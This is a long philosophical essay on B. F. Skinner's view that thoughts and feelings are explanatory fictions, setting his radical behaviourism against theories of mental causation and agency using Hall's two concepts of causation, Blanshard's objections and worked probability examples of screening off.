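# Skinner's view of thoughts and feelings as fictions, mental causation, and what it takes to be an agent

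## Actions, mental states and causes

A woman is thirsty and believes that there is water in the jug on the far table. She crosses the room, pours a glass and drinks. The ordinary explanation is that she crossed the room because she was thirsty and thought there was water in the jug. Most people take this explanation to name causes. They think the thirst and the belief are states inside the woman that set her legs moving, much as a hand sets a swing moving. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–90) thought that they were wrong, and that the real causes of what people do lie in their environment. The most widely held philosophical theory of action agrees with the ordinary view that such mental states cause actions.

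The ordinary reading describes mental causation, in which a mental state causes behaviour or another mental state. Examples include seeing a frisbee coming and jumping to catch it, or a train of thought in which one idea leads to the next. The philosophical problem began with Descartes, who held that the mind is immaterial and so had to explain how it could move a body. Most philosophers have since given up the idea of immaterial minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Mental Causation*, but the problem remains. Even if the woman's belief is a state of her brain, one can still ask whether the fact that it is about water helped cause her to walk.

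Nobody disputes that thirst and drinking go together, but there is disagreement about what "because" means when we say that people drink because they are thirsty. The word does not always indicate a cause. For example, six is even because it is divisible by two, but its divisibility does not cause it to be even.

### Actions and movements

Crossing the room is something the woman does. If two porters carry her across on a stretcher, her body ends up in the same place, but the crossing is their doing. Philosophers usually illustrate this distinction with an arm. Wittgenstein, in the *Philosophical Investigations*, asks what remains of my raising my arm once one takes away the arm's going up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Action* gives a contrasting case in which someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm rises without the sleeper raising it. The Internet Encyclopedia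 of Philosophy's article *Mental Causation* distinguishes a blink, which is a mere movement, from a wink, which is something a person does to get someone's attention.

If raising an arm is the arm's rising plus something else, a theory of action has to identify the something else. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all took it to be a desire, a volition or an act of will that causes the movement. The modern causal theory of action gives that role to beliefs, desires and intentions. But *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) attributes the question of what this something else is to an imagined interlocutor whom Wittgenstein goes on to reject, and several other philosophers deny that an action consists of a movement plus an extra ingredient. They may be right. A theory of action still has to explain how the tickled sleeper differs from someone who raises an arm, whether or not the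 explanation involves an added part.

On the view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, whether someone did something on purpose depends on how the event is described. Suppose a man turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. He turned on the light on purpose, but he did not alert the burglar on purpose, even though these are two descriptions of one event. Alerting the burglar is still an action of his, because he did it on purpose under the description "turning on the light".

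An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to or in. Fire acts on a log in a weak sense. A cat stalking a bird acts in a stronger sense, and a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes a further class of actions, the things people do for reasons. In contemporary philosophy, "agency" most often means the capacity to do things on purpose, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Agency* also describes simpler kinds, which organisms without beliefs or desires may have.

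### Beliefs, desires and feelings

The woman believes *that there is water in the jug*. The words after "believes" give the content of her belief, which is what the belief is about or says. A belief is true or false because of its content. If somebody emptied the jug an hour ago, her belief is false, but she will still cross the room. Her walk fits her belief, and the jug's actual state does not change it until she gets there. A desire also has content, but it is not true or false. Drinking satisfies her desire to drink, and an empty jug frustrates it. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*, which, despite its name, has nothing to do with doing things on purpose.

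Beliefs and desires explain behaviour in pairs. Someone who believed there was water in the jug but did not want any would have no reason to get up, and a thirsty person who believed the jug was empty would go to the tap instead. Aristotle set out this pattern as a practical syllogism, an inference that ends in action. One premise gives the goal (to drink) and the other gives a way of reaching it (there is water in that jug). Davidson at first thought having an intention was no more than having such a pair. Many philosophers now treat intention as a further state, largely because of Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s. A man may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but still not set out until he forms the intention to go.

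Feelings such as pains, itches and tickles differ from beliefs in having a felt character, meaning that there is something it is like to have them. A boy who smiles because of the way his food tastes does so because of how something feels to him. A girl may walk to school by a particular route because she believes it is the shortest, but that belief need not feel like anything.

"Thirst" can mean the dry, nagging feeling or the desire for a drink, which has a content. It can also mean a drive, a more basic mechanism that need not represent anything. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, has argued that a drive can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as a desire can. "She drank because she was thirsty" might therefore refer to a feeling, a desire or a drive, and an argument that rules out one of them as a cause may not rule out the other two.

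### Two senses of "cause"

Whether any of these states causes the walk depends partly on what causation is. The philosopher Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations that usually, but not always, occur together.

He calls the first *dependence*. An event *c* is a cause of a separate event *e* in this sense if *e* would not have happened without *c*. Writing O*c* for "*c* occurs" and □→ for "if it were so that …, it would be so that …", the condition is

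¬O*c* □→ ¬O*e*

where *c* and *e* both in fact occur. This is the difference-making sense of "cause". Hall's example is a bombing mission. Suzy flies the bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have gone on to shoot Suzy down. Without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing, so the bombing depends on the shot. Yet nothing travels from Billy's guns to Suzy's plane, and she never knows that the fight took place.

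The second relation is *production*, in which one event brings about another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and smashes it. Her throw produced the smash, but the smash did not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock was right behind and would have broken the bottle anyway.

On Hall's account, the two relations obey different rules. Production runs through an unbroken chain of intermediate events, like the flight of the rock, and it is transitive, so if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C. Dependence need not have either feature. Suppose the enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him that morning. If it had failed, he would not have been in the air and Billy would not have fired. Billy's shot therefore depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot, but it would be absurd to conclude that the alarm helped to cause the bombing.

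Claims of dependence also need care when two things have a common source. A shortage of water in the woman's body, for example, might give her a dry feeling and separately make her start walking. Someone might argue that the feeling caused the walk because, if she had not felt dry, she could not have been short of water, and so would not have walked. That argument goes back from the feeling to its source and then forward to the walk, and it would make every side effect a cause. Hall adopts a rule from Tim Maudlin that blocks it. The rule is to change the world at the moment of the supposed cause just enough to remove that event, keep everything else at that moment the same, and work out what would follow under the laws of nature. If the feeling is removed and the shortage remains, the woman still walks, so the walk does not depend on the feeling.

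In both senses, a cause is normally one of many. People say that lightning caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen and the dry wood, though a full list of causes would include them. Similarly, the woman's belief can be a cause even if her hot afternoon and all the earlier occasions on which she found water in that jug were causes too.

Hall's division is still debated. He concedes that production seems the more central notion, and that people's judgements about the escort pilot waver. Michael Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, reports that many philosophers have accepted the two concepts, but he proposes that there is a single causal reality, which we talk about at two levels. Max Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews the main theories, from regularities and probabilities to interventions and physical processes, and concludes that none can give a complete reductive analysis,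 though some distinguish useful concepts. The difference between the escort pilot and the rock is still clear enough to separate two questions about the woman. One is whether she would have stayed in her chair if she had lacked the belief and everything else had been the same. The other is whether an unbroken process runs from the belief to her legs. Someone could be confident that the answer to the first is yes without knowing the answer to the second.

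### Three behaviourisms

Three different doctrines go by the name of behaviourism. Methodological behaviourism is the rule that scientific psychology should study behaviour, which anyone can observe, and leave out mental states, which are private. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, said that psychology's goal was to predict and control behaviour, and denied that introspection was an essential part of its methods. A psychologist can follow this rule and still believe that thoughts exist. Logical behaviourism is a claim about the meaning of mental words. On this view, to say that a man believes he has a dental appointment at two o'clock is to say how he tends to behave, which includes turning up at two. The belief then cannot cause him to turn up, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Skinner's own doctrine, radical behaviourism, is the claim that behaviour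 is explained by the environment and the organism's history of interacting with it. It allows that private events exist. In a passage from *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he insisted that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter, though not public".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Behaviorism* finds elements of all three in Skinner, who sometimes offered to translate mental words into talk of behaviour. They are still worth distinguishing, because an objection to one may not apply to the others. In 1957, for instance, Roderick Chisholm raised a well-known objection to logical behaviourism. If a man turns up at two o'clock, this shows that he believes he has an appointment only if he also wants to keep it, so the behavioural translation of "believes" needs another mental word, "wants". That is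 a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but much less of one for someone who claims only that the causes of the man's punctuality lie in his past.

### Why agency depends on the answer

Suppose that the woman's thirst and belief are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have causes but no effects. She would still cross the room, and an onlooker would see no difference, but no one could truthfully say that her thirst and belief caused her to cross it.

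On the usual view, a wink differs from a blink because an intention causes the wink. If intentions cause nothing, the distinction between raising an arm and an arm's rising needs another basis. Anscombe had already looked to the special knowledge people have of what they are doing, and others to the movement's purpose, which they refuse to analyse in terms of causes. The distinction could survive, but it would have to rest on something like these accounts.

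The same difficulty arises for responsibility. Suppose the water in the jug was the last in the house and somebody was saving it for a sick child. Whether to resent the woman for drinking it seems to depend on whether she knew that. But if her knowledge had no influence on what she did, it is hard to see why it should matter so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mental causation describes a person in this position as apparently "a mere passive observer" of her own body. Gratitude and resentment, which P. F. Strawson thought central to how people deal with one another, would then seem to have no object.

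A river runs to the sea, but nobody thinks the sea is its goal. When the woman heads for the jug, drinking is her goal. On the usual account, this is because she is in a state that represents drinking as the thing to bring about, and that state is moving her. On non-causal theories of action, having a goal does not consist in being moved by such a state, so defenders of these theories still have to explain why the woman has a goal and the river doesn't.

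## What Skinner meant by calling thoughts and feelings fictions

Skinner had an answer to why the woman has a goal and the river doesn't. She heads for the jug because going to a jug got her a drink when she was short of water before. The river has no such history, since reaching the sea has never made it more likely to flow that way again. The answer comes from his laboratory work on *operant behaviour*, behaviour whose frequency depends on its past consequences.

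### How consequences change behaviour

In his 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner describes a simple experiment. The experimenter puts a hungry pigeon in a quiet box and feeds it from an electrically operated tray until it eats readily. He then watches the bird's head against a scale on the far wall and picks a height that the head seldom reaches. From then on, he opens the tray briefly whenever the head rises above that line. Almost at once, the head crosses the line more often. It also starts to cross higher lines, so the experimenter can raise the requirement. Within a minute or two, the bird's posture has changed so much that the top of its head rarely drops below the first line.

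Each raising of the head is a *response*, and the food is a *reinforcer*. The relation between the situation, the response and the food is the *contingency of reinforcement*. The food comes after the response is over, so it can only change how likely the bird is to make the same kind of response again. Skinner called the whole class of such responses an *operant*. The class includes any movement that has the required effect, which here is lifting the head past the line. Nothing in the box triggers the head-raising the way a stimulus triggers a reflex.

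The trained pigeon stretches its neck only when it is hungry, and if the food stops coming, the stretching dies out. A pigeon that was fed for only some of its responses may respond as many as 10,000 more times after the food stops before it more or less gives up. An experimenter can also build up a movement that the bird would hardly ever make unprompted. He feeds the bird first for turning slightly towards a spot on the wall, then only for moving closer, then only for touching the spot, and in two or three minutes it is pecking there.

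On Skinner's account, food makes a pigeon's response more likely just by following it in time. The response doesn't have to produce the food, and the bird doesn't have to see any connection between them. When Skinner gave pigeons food every fifteen seconds regardless of what they were doing, they began hopping from one foot to the other, bowing, or turning sharply to one side. Whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived became more likely, so the bird was more likely to be doing it when food arrived again.

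### Purpose

Skinner explained purposeful behaviour by its past consequences. When a man walks down the street to post a letter, the posting is still in the future, so it cannot cause the walk. The usual explanation is that his present idea of posting the letter moves him. Skinner's was that he walks because of what followed similar walks before. In his reply to the American philosopher Brand Blanshard in *The Problem of Consciousness* (1967), Skinner called operant reinforcement "simply a more effective formulation of purpose" and compared it to natural selection. A spider spins a web because webs fed earlier spiders, not because this web will catch a fly.

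Suppose a man goes round a room opening drawers and lifting magazines. Skinner argued that when we say he is looking for his glasses, all we add to a description of his movements is a guess about their causes, roughly that when he did such things in the past he found his glasses. The man makes the same sort of guess when he tells us what he is looking for, and he can get it wrong. For example, someone may say he is going out to post a letter, and post one, but go mainly because he has several times met somebody important to him on that walk.

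People often get things right the first time, however, when there seems to be no history of reinforcement to explain their success. The behaviour analyst David Palmer raises this problem in his foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969). A driver finds the way to Boston by looking at a map, not by getting a little closer on each trip. Skinner's answer was that following instructions is itself an operant. Other people have reinforced it since childhood ("turn left", "raise your hand"), so a new string of instructions can produce a new sequence of behaviour at once. This extends the theory to the driver, but the explanation now depends on her responding correctly to a combination of words she has never met before. Many psychologists would say that this ability is the understanding Skinner hoped to do without.

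### Invented causes and real by-products

Skinner made two claims about what goes on inside people, and they are easily confused. The first is that many of the inner causes people cite are invented. People say that a professor turns up in the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, forgets to set the reading because it slipped his mind, and gives disorganised lectures because his ideas are confused. In each case, the only evidence for the state of mind is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Skinner called such a cause an *explanatory fiction*. His examples include habits, intelligence and the "disordered personality" to which people attribute delinquency.

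Some of these fictions are less real than others. A woman who plays the piano well has musical ability, but that only means that she plays well, so it is a mistake to offer the ability as the cause of her playing. But Skinner thought that an inner man who steers the body as a driver steers a car did not exist at all. He also criticised physical explanations such as "shell shock", a First World War diagnosis that attributed soldiers' behaviour to damage in the nervous system that nobody had observed. He said inner explanations were acceptable if there was independent evidence for them.

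His other claim concerns private events, such as a toothache, a pounding heart or a sentence spoken silently to oneself. He accepted that these are real but usually denied that they cause behaviour. For example, a dinner bell makes a man think of dinner and makes his mouth water. Skinner saw no evidence that the thought makes his mouth water, or that it is more than a side effect of the bell and the man's history with it.

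"Thoughts and feelings are fictions" is therefore accurate for the invented causes and misleading for the private events. The same word can refer to either. "A thought" is a private event if it means a silent sentence, but a fiction if it means a non-physical item that exists before the words and gives rise to them. Skinner treated mental images in a similar way. When someone dreams of a wolf, there is no wolf, and he held that there is no representation of a wolf either, only the activity of seeing without its usual object. In a passage of *About Behaviorism* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he blamed "mental fictions" on ignorance of what the environment does.

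### The pigeon that turned clockwise

"Behaviorism at Fifty", a 1963 paper that Skinner reprinted in the 1969 book, contains his best-known illustration of how readily people supply such causes. In front of a class, a demonstrator used food to train a hungry pigeon to turn in clockwise circles. Students then wrote down what they had seen, and Skinner rewrote five of their statements.

| A student's report | Skinner's version |
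|---|---|
| The training made the pigeon expect reinforcement for the right behaviour. | The pigeon got reinforcement when it behaved in a given way. |
| It walked around hoping that something would bring the food back. | It walked around until the food container appeared again. |
| It observed that a certain behaviour seemed to produce a particular result. | A certain behaviour produced a particular result. |
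| It felt that its action would bring food. | Food came when it acted in a given way. |
| It came to associate its action with the click of the food dispenser. | The click stood in a certain relation in time to its action. |

Skinner's versions describe the contingencies. The students' versions add an effect on the pigeon, through the verbs "expect", "hope", "observe", "feel" and "associate". Everyone could see that the bird turned more often and more skilfully, but the students reported a different effect. Skinner thought they were describing what they would have felt in the pigeon's place.

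The demonstration shows how quickly people go beyond what they have observed, but not that they were wrong. A pigeon that walks around until the food comes back may or may not be expecting food, and the demonstration could not have shown which. In his rewriting, Skinner leaves out the expectation without testing for it.

### Learning to name what nobody else can feel

The students had learned words like "hope" from other people, who could not feel the students' hopes, just as the students could not feel the pigeon's. Skinner had explained how this is possible in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* (1945), and he explained it again in 1953. Parents can teach a child the word "red" by approving when she says it in front of red things and not otherwise, because they see the colour too. They can teach her to say "my tooth is broken" in the same way, but they cannot feel whether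 it aches.

Skinner described several ways around the problem. Adults can go by something public that usually accompanies the pain, such as a damaged tooth, or by what the child does, such as holding her jaw or crying. People also extend words for public things to private ones that have something in common with them. Skinner told Blanshard that a sharp pain is the kind of pain a sharp object causes. A child may also learn to describe what she is doing while others can see it, and later use the same words when the behaviour has shrunk until only she can detect it, as when she talks to herself silently. Leigland (2014), in *Contingency Horizon*, counts four such arrangements in Skinner's work.

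None of them is reliable, because the public sign and the private event do not always occur together. A teacher can show someone orange beside red but cannot show them diffidence beside embarrassment, so people learn to distinguish those feelings much less precisely. Nobody can successfully challenge a man who claims to have a headache to get out of a chore. Skinner thought the man himself has the same problem, because he learned to notice and name his inner states from people who could not observe them. When he says "I was on the point of going home", he may be reporting some bodily readiness to leave, or he may be inferring it from his circumstances, as anyone else who knew them could.

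Skinner concluded that being close to our own feelings gives us no special knowledge of why we act. He still thought self-reports were sometimes useful, because people have been watching themselves for years and know their own histories. His argument is a good reason to be cautious about what people say of their moods, especially when they draw fine distinctions, but it is much weaker evidence that moods have no effects. Someone who cannot tell diffidence from embarrassment might still behave differently in the two states.

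### Hitler, Newton and Othello

Blanshard, who held that consciousness is not physical, tried to show how strange Skinner's position was by applying it to particular people. If Skinner was right, Blanshard said, Hitler's hatred of the Jews contributed nothing to his orders to exterminate them, Newton's ideas about gravitation never affected what he wrote, and writers who showed Othello driven by jealousy were under an illusion.

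Skinner said that Blanshard had correctly paraphrased the principle that "ideas, motives, and feelings have no part in determining conduct". He objected only to the reason Blanshard gave for it, that science can take no account of what it cannot observe. Skinner replied that a science of behaviour must include anything that determines conduct, however hard it is to observe.

He then went through the cases. We infer Hitler's hatred from many things he said and did. Hitler had more to go on, because he could also detect small-scale actions that nobody else saw and the responses of his own autonomic nervous system (the part that controls heartbeat and sweating). But none of these things caused any of the others. Events in Hitler's personal history caused them all, and anyone who wants to prevent genocide has to change environments. Newton knew of things he had almost said or written, but the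 ideas he almost expressed did not cause the ones he did express. Othello's jealousy did not cause his jealous acts. Iago's scheming caused both the jealousy and the murder, just as Othello's self-inflicted wound caused both his pain and his death.

The reply uses both of Skinner's claims, that non-physical hatred is a fiction and that hatred as a set of bodily responses and half-suppressed actions is real but does not cause what a person does. The second claim is more surprising, and a person could reject it without believing in anything non-physical. In the difference-making sense of "cause", it commits Skinner to saying that Othello would still have smothered Desdemona without his jealousy, if Iago's lies and everything else had stayed the same. Skinner gave no evidence for this. The comparison with the wound does not help, because we have independent reason to think that a stab can kill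 someone who feels nothing, but no such reason to think that Othello would have killed Desdemona without jealousy.

### Link or by-product?

Skinner had not always gone so far. Let *E* be an event in the environment, *P* a private event and *B* a piece of behaviour. They might form a chain,

*E* → *P* → *B*

or a fork,

*P* ← *E* → *B*

In the chain, the private event helps to cause the behaviour, even though someone who knows about *E* may be able to predict *B* without mentioning *P*. The private event has no effect on the behaviour in the fork. Blanshard's retort that you do not get rid of a car's engine by leaving it out of your explanation works against someone who accepts the chain, but in 1967 Skinner was defending the fork.

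In his 1953 book, Skinner had defended both the view that private events can be causes and the view that they usually are not. He described a causal chain from going without water to thirst to drinking. The objection to inner states, he wrote, was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to an analysis relating behaviour to outside conditions. He also described people stirring up their own emotions by going over an event privately, which makes a private event a cause. But elsewhere in the book he wrote that a private event is "at best no more than a link in a causal chain", and usually not even that. We may think before we act, he said, but the thought does not cause the action, because the same variables account for both. In "Behaviorism at Fifty", Skinner was again more permissive, allowing that a complete causal account might mention inner "way stations" and writing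 of people describing inner states "before or after they have affected behavior".

Part of the conflict may be verbal. Skinner generally kept the word "cause" for external conditions, so he could have thought of thirst as a link in the chain without calling it a cause. That does not explain why he denied that an action is even a *consequence* of the thought before it. I suspect he denied this because his experiments never required him to choose between the chain and the fork. If an experimenter only changes the environment and records behaviour, both can lead to the same results. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the private event while keeping the environment and the person's history the same.

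### The dispute among behaviour analysts

Skinner's successors, who call their field behaviour analysis, have developed this view in different ways. Moore (1984), in *On privacy, causes, and contingencies*, gives private events a place in causal explanations. They can be responses, reinforce other responses, or serve as the occasion for a response, as a twinge in a tooth might be the occasion for ringing the dentist. But Moore adds that whatever a private event contributes can presumably be traced to a public event that gave it this role. Leigland also thinks private events may help produce overt behaviour.

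William Baum (2011) disagrees. In *No Need for Private Events in a Science of Behavior*, he argues that private events have no place in a science, whether or not they exist, because nobody can measure them. He thinks science loses nothing by leaving them out, because behaviour is extended in time. If we describe activities that go on for a while, instead of looking for a cause just before each separate response, we don't need private events to explain behaviour. He accepts that other people shape how a child talks about pain, but he does not think the child is reporting something inside her. What she says depends largely on who is there, and she may say nothing in front of children who would make fun of her.

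Baum scorns Skinner's view that private events are just like public ones except for being private. He asks how anyone could know this, and compares it to saying that a fake diamond is just like a real one except that it is fake. Catania (2011) defended Skinner in *On Baum's Public Claim That He Has No Significant Private Events*. *A Non-mediational Approach to Emotions and Feelings* (2019) criticises Skinner on different grounds, for treating "I am depressed" like "I have a stone in my shoe", as if depression were an object hidden under the skin.

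Much of this depends on whether private events are permanently hidden or only hidden for now. Skinner thought the boundary between private and public moved as instruments improved, and pointed out that silent speech can involve slight, detectable movements of the speech organs. Baum agrees that nerve activity, glandular secretions and muscle contractions inside the body can become public, but he denies that thoughts and feelings are among them. He asks who could corroborate it if a machine printed out "I shot the sheriff" as somebody's thought.

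That makes thoughts hard to measure, but it is not evidence that they have no effects. Baum argues only that a science of behaviour can do without thoughts. Moore and Leigland are closer to common sense than Skinner was in 1967. They can allow that Othello's jealousy helped bring about the murder, so long as the explanation goes on to include Iago.

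## Skinner's arguments against inner causes

Skinner used the term *mentalism* for explaining behaviour by inner states or processes. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, applies it to any explanation that traces behaviour to states that psychologists cannot observe and cannot describe in the same terms as stimuli and responses. Those states may be entirely physical, so a psychologist who treats the mind as the brain's software also counts as a mentalist.

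Skinner gave four arguments against mentalism in the third chapter of *Science and Human Behavior*, where he repeatedly used the example of a man and a glass of water.

### Circularity

1. People infer the inner state from the behaviour they want to explain.
2. A state inferred from a piece of behaviour cannot explain that behaviour.
3. So the inner state does not explain the behaviour.

Skinner's talk of explanatory fictions rests on this argument, and he found the same fault in older science. People once attributed a rolling stone's motion to its *vis viva* (living force) and the healing of wounds to a *vis medicatrix* (healing power), but their only evidence for either was the motion or healing it was supposed to explain.

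The second premise is too strong. A householder who finds footprints in the snow infers that someone crossed her garden, and the crossing explains the footprints. Even if she has no other evidence, her explanation isn't empty, because the visitor might have done other things too, such as leave the gate open. An inner cause is empty only if ascribing it adds nothing to a description of the behaviour. That may be true of "musical ability", but if an animal is thirsty, we can expect it to do other things besides drink, such as work for water or put up with a bitter taste.

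The first premise is often false as well. Physiologists can tell that someone is short of water by measuring the concentration of the blood, without waiting to see whether he drinks. So Skinner's argument works only against explanations that have no independent evidence for the inner cause.

Skinner's own theory needs the same defence. A reinforcer is anything that makes a response more likely by following it, so it seems empty to say that a pigeon pecks more often because food is a reinforcer. Blanshard made the related complaint that nothing in the physical properties of sugar and quinine explains why a child who has tasted both will take the sugar again and avoid the quinine. The common-sense explanation is that one is pleasant and the other is not, but Skinner could not use it. The psychologist Paul Meehl had answered the charge of circularity in 1950. Once experimenters have found that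 food strengthens one response, they can predict that it will strengthen others, and the prediction might fail. That is a good answer, but anyone who accepts it for food should also accept it for thirst.

### The unfinished chain

1. An inner cause of behaviour has causes of its own, which lead back outside the organism.
2. An explanation that stops at the inner cause is unfinished.
3. So the inner cause is not the real cause.

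Skinner argued that if a man steals a loaf of bread because he is hungry, we still have to find out what made him hungry. Likewise, a clinician who attributes a patient's troubles to anxiety has not yet said what to do about them. Both premises are reasonable, but to conclude that hunger and anxiety are not real causes, Skinner has to assume that a cause with a cause of its own is not a real cause, which is false. In Blanshard's example, every chug of a car's engine has earlier causes, which are therefore more remote causes of the car's running, but the car still needs its engine.

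If having a cause disqualified something from being a cause, environmental events would be disqualified too. The man was hungry because he had no money, and he had no money because the factory closed. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* points out that operant behaviour belongs to a chain of events with no clear beginning or end, so researchers have to decide which events in it to call causes. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, whom Moore quotes, compared behaviourists to people who are satisfied that the Big Bang caused the present state of the universe and do not care what happened in between.

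The argument works better against mental states that are supposed to *initiate* behaviour, with no source beyond themselves. Moore distinguishes these from states that *mediate* between a stimulus and a response. An uncaused act of will would be an initiating state, and an explanation that ended there would close off the inquiry Skinner wanted to pursue. But if a hot afternoon makes a woman thirsty and she crosses a room for water, her thirst is a mediating state. It can cause her to cross the room even though the heat caused the thirst.

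### Leaving out the middle link

1. An outside event causes the inner state, and the inner state causes the behaviour.
2. If each link follows lawfully from the one before, the behaviour follows lawfully from the outside event.
3. So a science of behaviour can relate the behaviour directly to the outside event and leave out the inner state.

This is Skinner's most interesting argument, because it grants that the inner state exists and is a cause. An experimenter can make a man more likely to drink a glass of water by keeping him without water, heating the room, making him exercise or salting his food. Skinner argues that if the experimenter knows how the first link in the chain, going without water, is related to the third, drinking, he doesn't need to consider the second, thirst.

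Some invented figures help to test this. Suppose that going without water affects an animal's drinking only by making it thirsty, and that

P(thirsty | deprived) = 0.9 and P(thirsty | not deprived) = 0.2

P(drinks | thirsty) = 0.8 and P(drinks | not thirsty) = 0.1

Here P(thirsty | deprived) means the probability that an animal is thirsty, given that it has gone without water. A deprived animal can drink because it is thirsty or drink anyway, so

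P(drinks | deprived) = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.73

The same calculation for an animal that has had water gives a probability of drinking of (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.24. So deprivation is a useful guide to drinking, as Skinner said. But an experimenter who also learns whether a deprived animal is thirsty can predict its drinking more accurately. Her estimate moves from 0.73 to 0.8 if it is thirsty and to 0.1 if it is not. One deprived animal in ten is not thirsty, and for those animals an estimate based on deprivation alone is far too high.

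Knowing about the deprivation is no further help once she knows about the thirst. A thirsty animal drinks with probability 0.8 whether or not it has been without water. Philosophers describe this by saying that thirst *screens off* deprivation from drinking. If *E* is the outside event, *I* the inner state and *B* the behaviour, *I* screens off *E* from *B* when

P(*B* | *I* and *E*) = P(*B* | *I*)

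Deprivation does not screen off thirst in the same way, because among deprived animals, the thirsty ones drink far more often. An experimenter who could know only one of the two facts about an animal would predict its drinking better by knowing whether it was thirsty.

Given that thirst makes some difference to drinking, she can ignore it without loss only if deprivation determines whether the animal is thirsty, so that P(thirsty | deprived) is 1 and P(thirsty | not deprived) is 0. Skinner saw that he needed a condition of this kind. He said that the first and third links must be lawfully related unless the chain has a "weak spot", where one link does not determine the next. A probability of 0.9 instead of 1 is a weak spot in that sense.

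Skinner could reply that the gap only reflects the experimenter's ignorance. If she also knew the temperature, what the animal had eaten and its entire history, perhaps she could say for certain whether it was thirsty. But no one has an animal's entire history, and a blood sample might do instead. Skinner conceded that independent information about the middle link would be preferable in one respect, because it concerns the animal's present state rather than a past that may be out of reach. He thought such information was seldom, if ever, available, which was a fair description in 1953 but could change as methods of measuring inner states improved.

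Even if deprivation did determine whether the animal was thirsty, thirst could still cause its behavior; we just wouldn't need to know about the thirst to predict the behavior. Someone who knows that the first domino in a row has fallen can predict that the last will fall without thinking about the ones in the middle, but the middle ones still have to fall for the last one to fall. The exclusion argument, a philosophical argument against mental causes, is similar to Skinner's, but with the brain as the cause of behavior instead of the environment.

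Screening off can also distinguish the chain from the fork, where a dry feeling is only a side effect of deprivation. In the chain, but not in the fork, deprived animals that have the feeling drink more often than deprived animals that lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* presents a theory of causation, due to Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, that includes this test. On their theory, *C* is a cause of *E* if *C* makes *E* more probable and no event earlier than *C*, or simultaneous with it, screens *E* off from *C*. Deprivation passes the test in the chain, because the thirst that screens it off comes later, but the feeling fails it in the fork. A researcher applying the test would need a way to measure the feeling, and could still reach the wrong conclusion. If sick animals neither felt dry nor drank, for example,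 the feeling would seem to affect drinking even though the sickness had prevented both.

### Several causes, one thirst

Skinner's chain has only one event at each end. In 1959, the experimental psychologist Neal Miller drew a diagram with three at each end. It began with three operations that make a rat thirsty: keeping it without water, feeding it dry food and injecting it with salt solution. It ended with three measures of the effect, which were how fast the rat pressed a bar for water, how much it drank, and how much bitter quinine it took to put the rat off drinking. A psychologist who relates each operation directly to each measure has 3 × 3 = 9 relations to study. If all three operations produce thirst and thirst affects all three measures, there are only 3 + 3 = 6. With ten operations and ten measures, there are 100 direct relations, but only 20 that run through thirst.

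The two diagrams also lead to different predictions. Suppose the earlier figures for drinking still hold, and a rat presses the bar with probability 0.6 when it is thirsty and 0.2 when it is not. Suppose too that the three operations affect what rats do only by making them thirsty to different degrees.

| Operation | P(thirsty) | P(drinks) | P(presses bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
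| Salt injection | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Dry food | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Every fall of 0.14 in drinking goes with a fall of 0.08 in bar-pressing. A psychologist who had filled in the first two rows and knew how often rats drank after dry food could therefore predict how often they would press the bar, without measuring thirst directly. If there were nine separate relations and no shared state, she could not work out the last figure from the others. Elliott Sober's *Black box inference* develops tests of this general kind, which compare a model that has an unobserved state between the observed causes and effects with one that has none.

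Skinner wrote that valid information about the middle link "can in no way alter" the relation between the first and the third. That is true, since what anyone believes about thirst does not change how often the rats press the bar. But a psychologist who believes that one state connects all these conditions has a reason to expect particular results in cases she has not tried. Skinner himself remarked that several ways of making an animal drink all raise the concentration of solutions in its body. This higher concentration is a shared middle link, although he did not use it to predict anything.

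The prediction can also fail, which casts doubt on the idea of a single state. Miller and two colleagues reported such a failure for hunger in 1950. Rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats when food was free but did not work as hard to get it. The rats seemed hungrier by the first measure and less hungry by the second, so a single quantity called hunger cannot explain both results. Skinner was sometimes right to suspect such words, but showing this took experiments on the middle link.

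### Control

1. The purpose of a science of behaviour is to predict and control behaviour.
2. People can change an inner state only by changing the environment.
3. So a science of behaviour should study how behaviour depends on the environment.

According to *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?*, behaviour analysts have generally accepted the first premise, and Skinner once wrote of "total control" of operant behaviour. He thought ignoring the argument had serious consequences. In his reply to Blanshard, he said teachers had spent more than two thousand years trying to stimulate minds, with little success, when they could have been arranging environments in which pupils would learn.

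Foxall, who has tried to combine radical behaviourism with explanations by belief and desire, thinks that behaviourism can predict and control behaviour but does not fully explain it. A cause also need not be something that anyone can control, since the moon causes the tides. Skinner himself counted genes among the causes of behaviour, though he noted that nobody could change them after conception.

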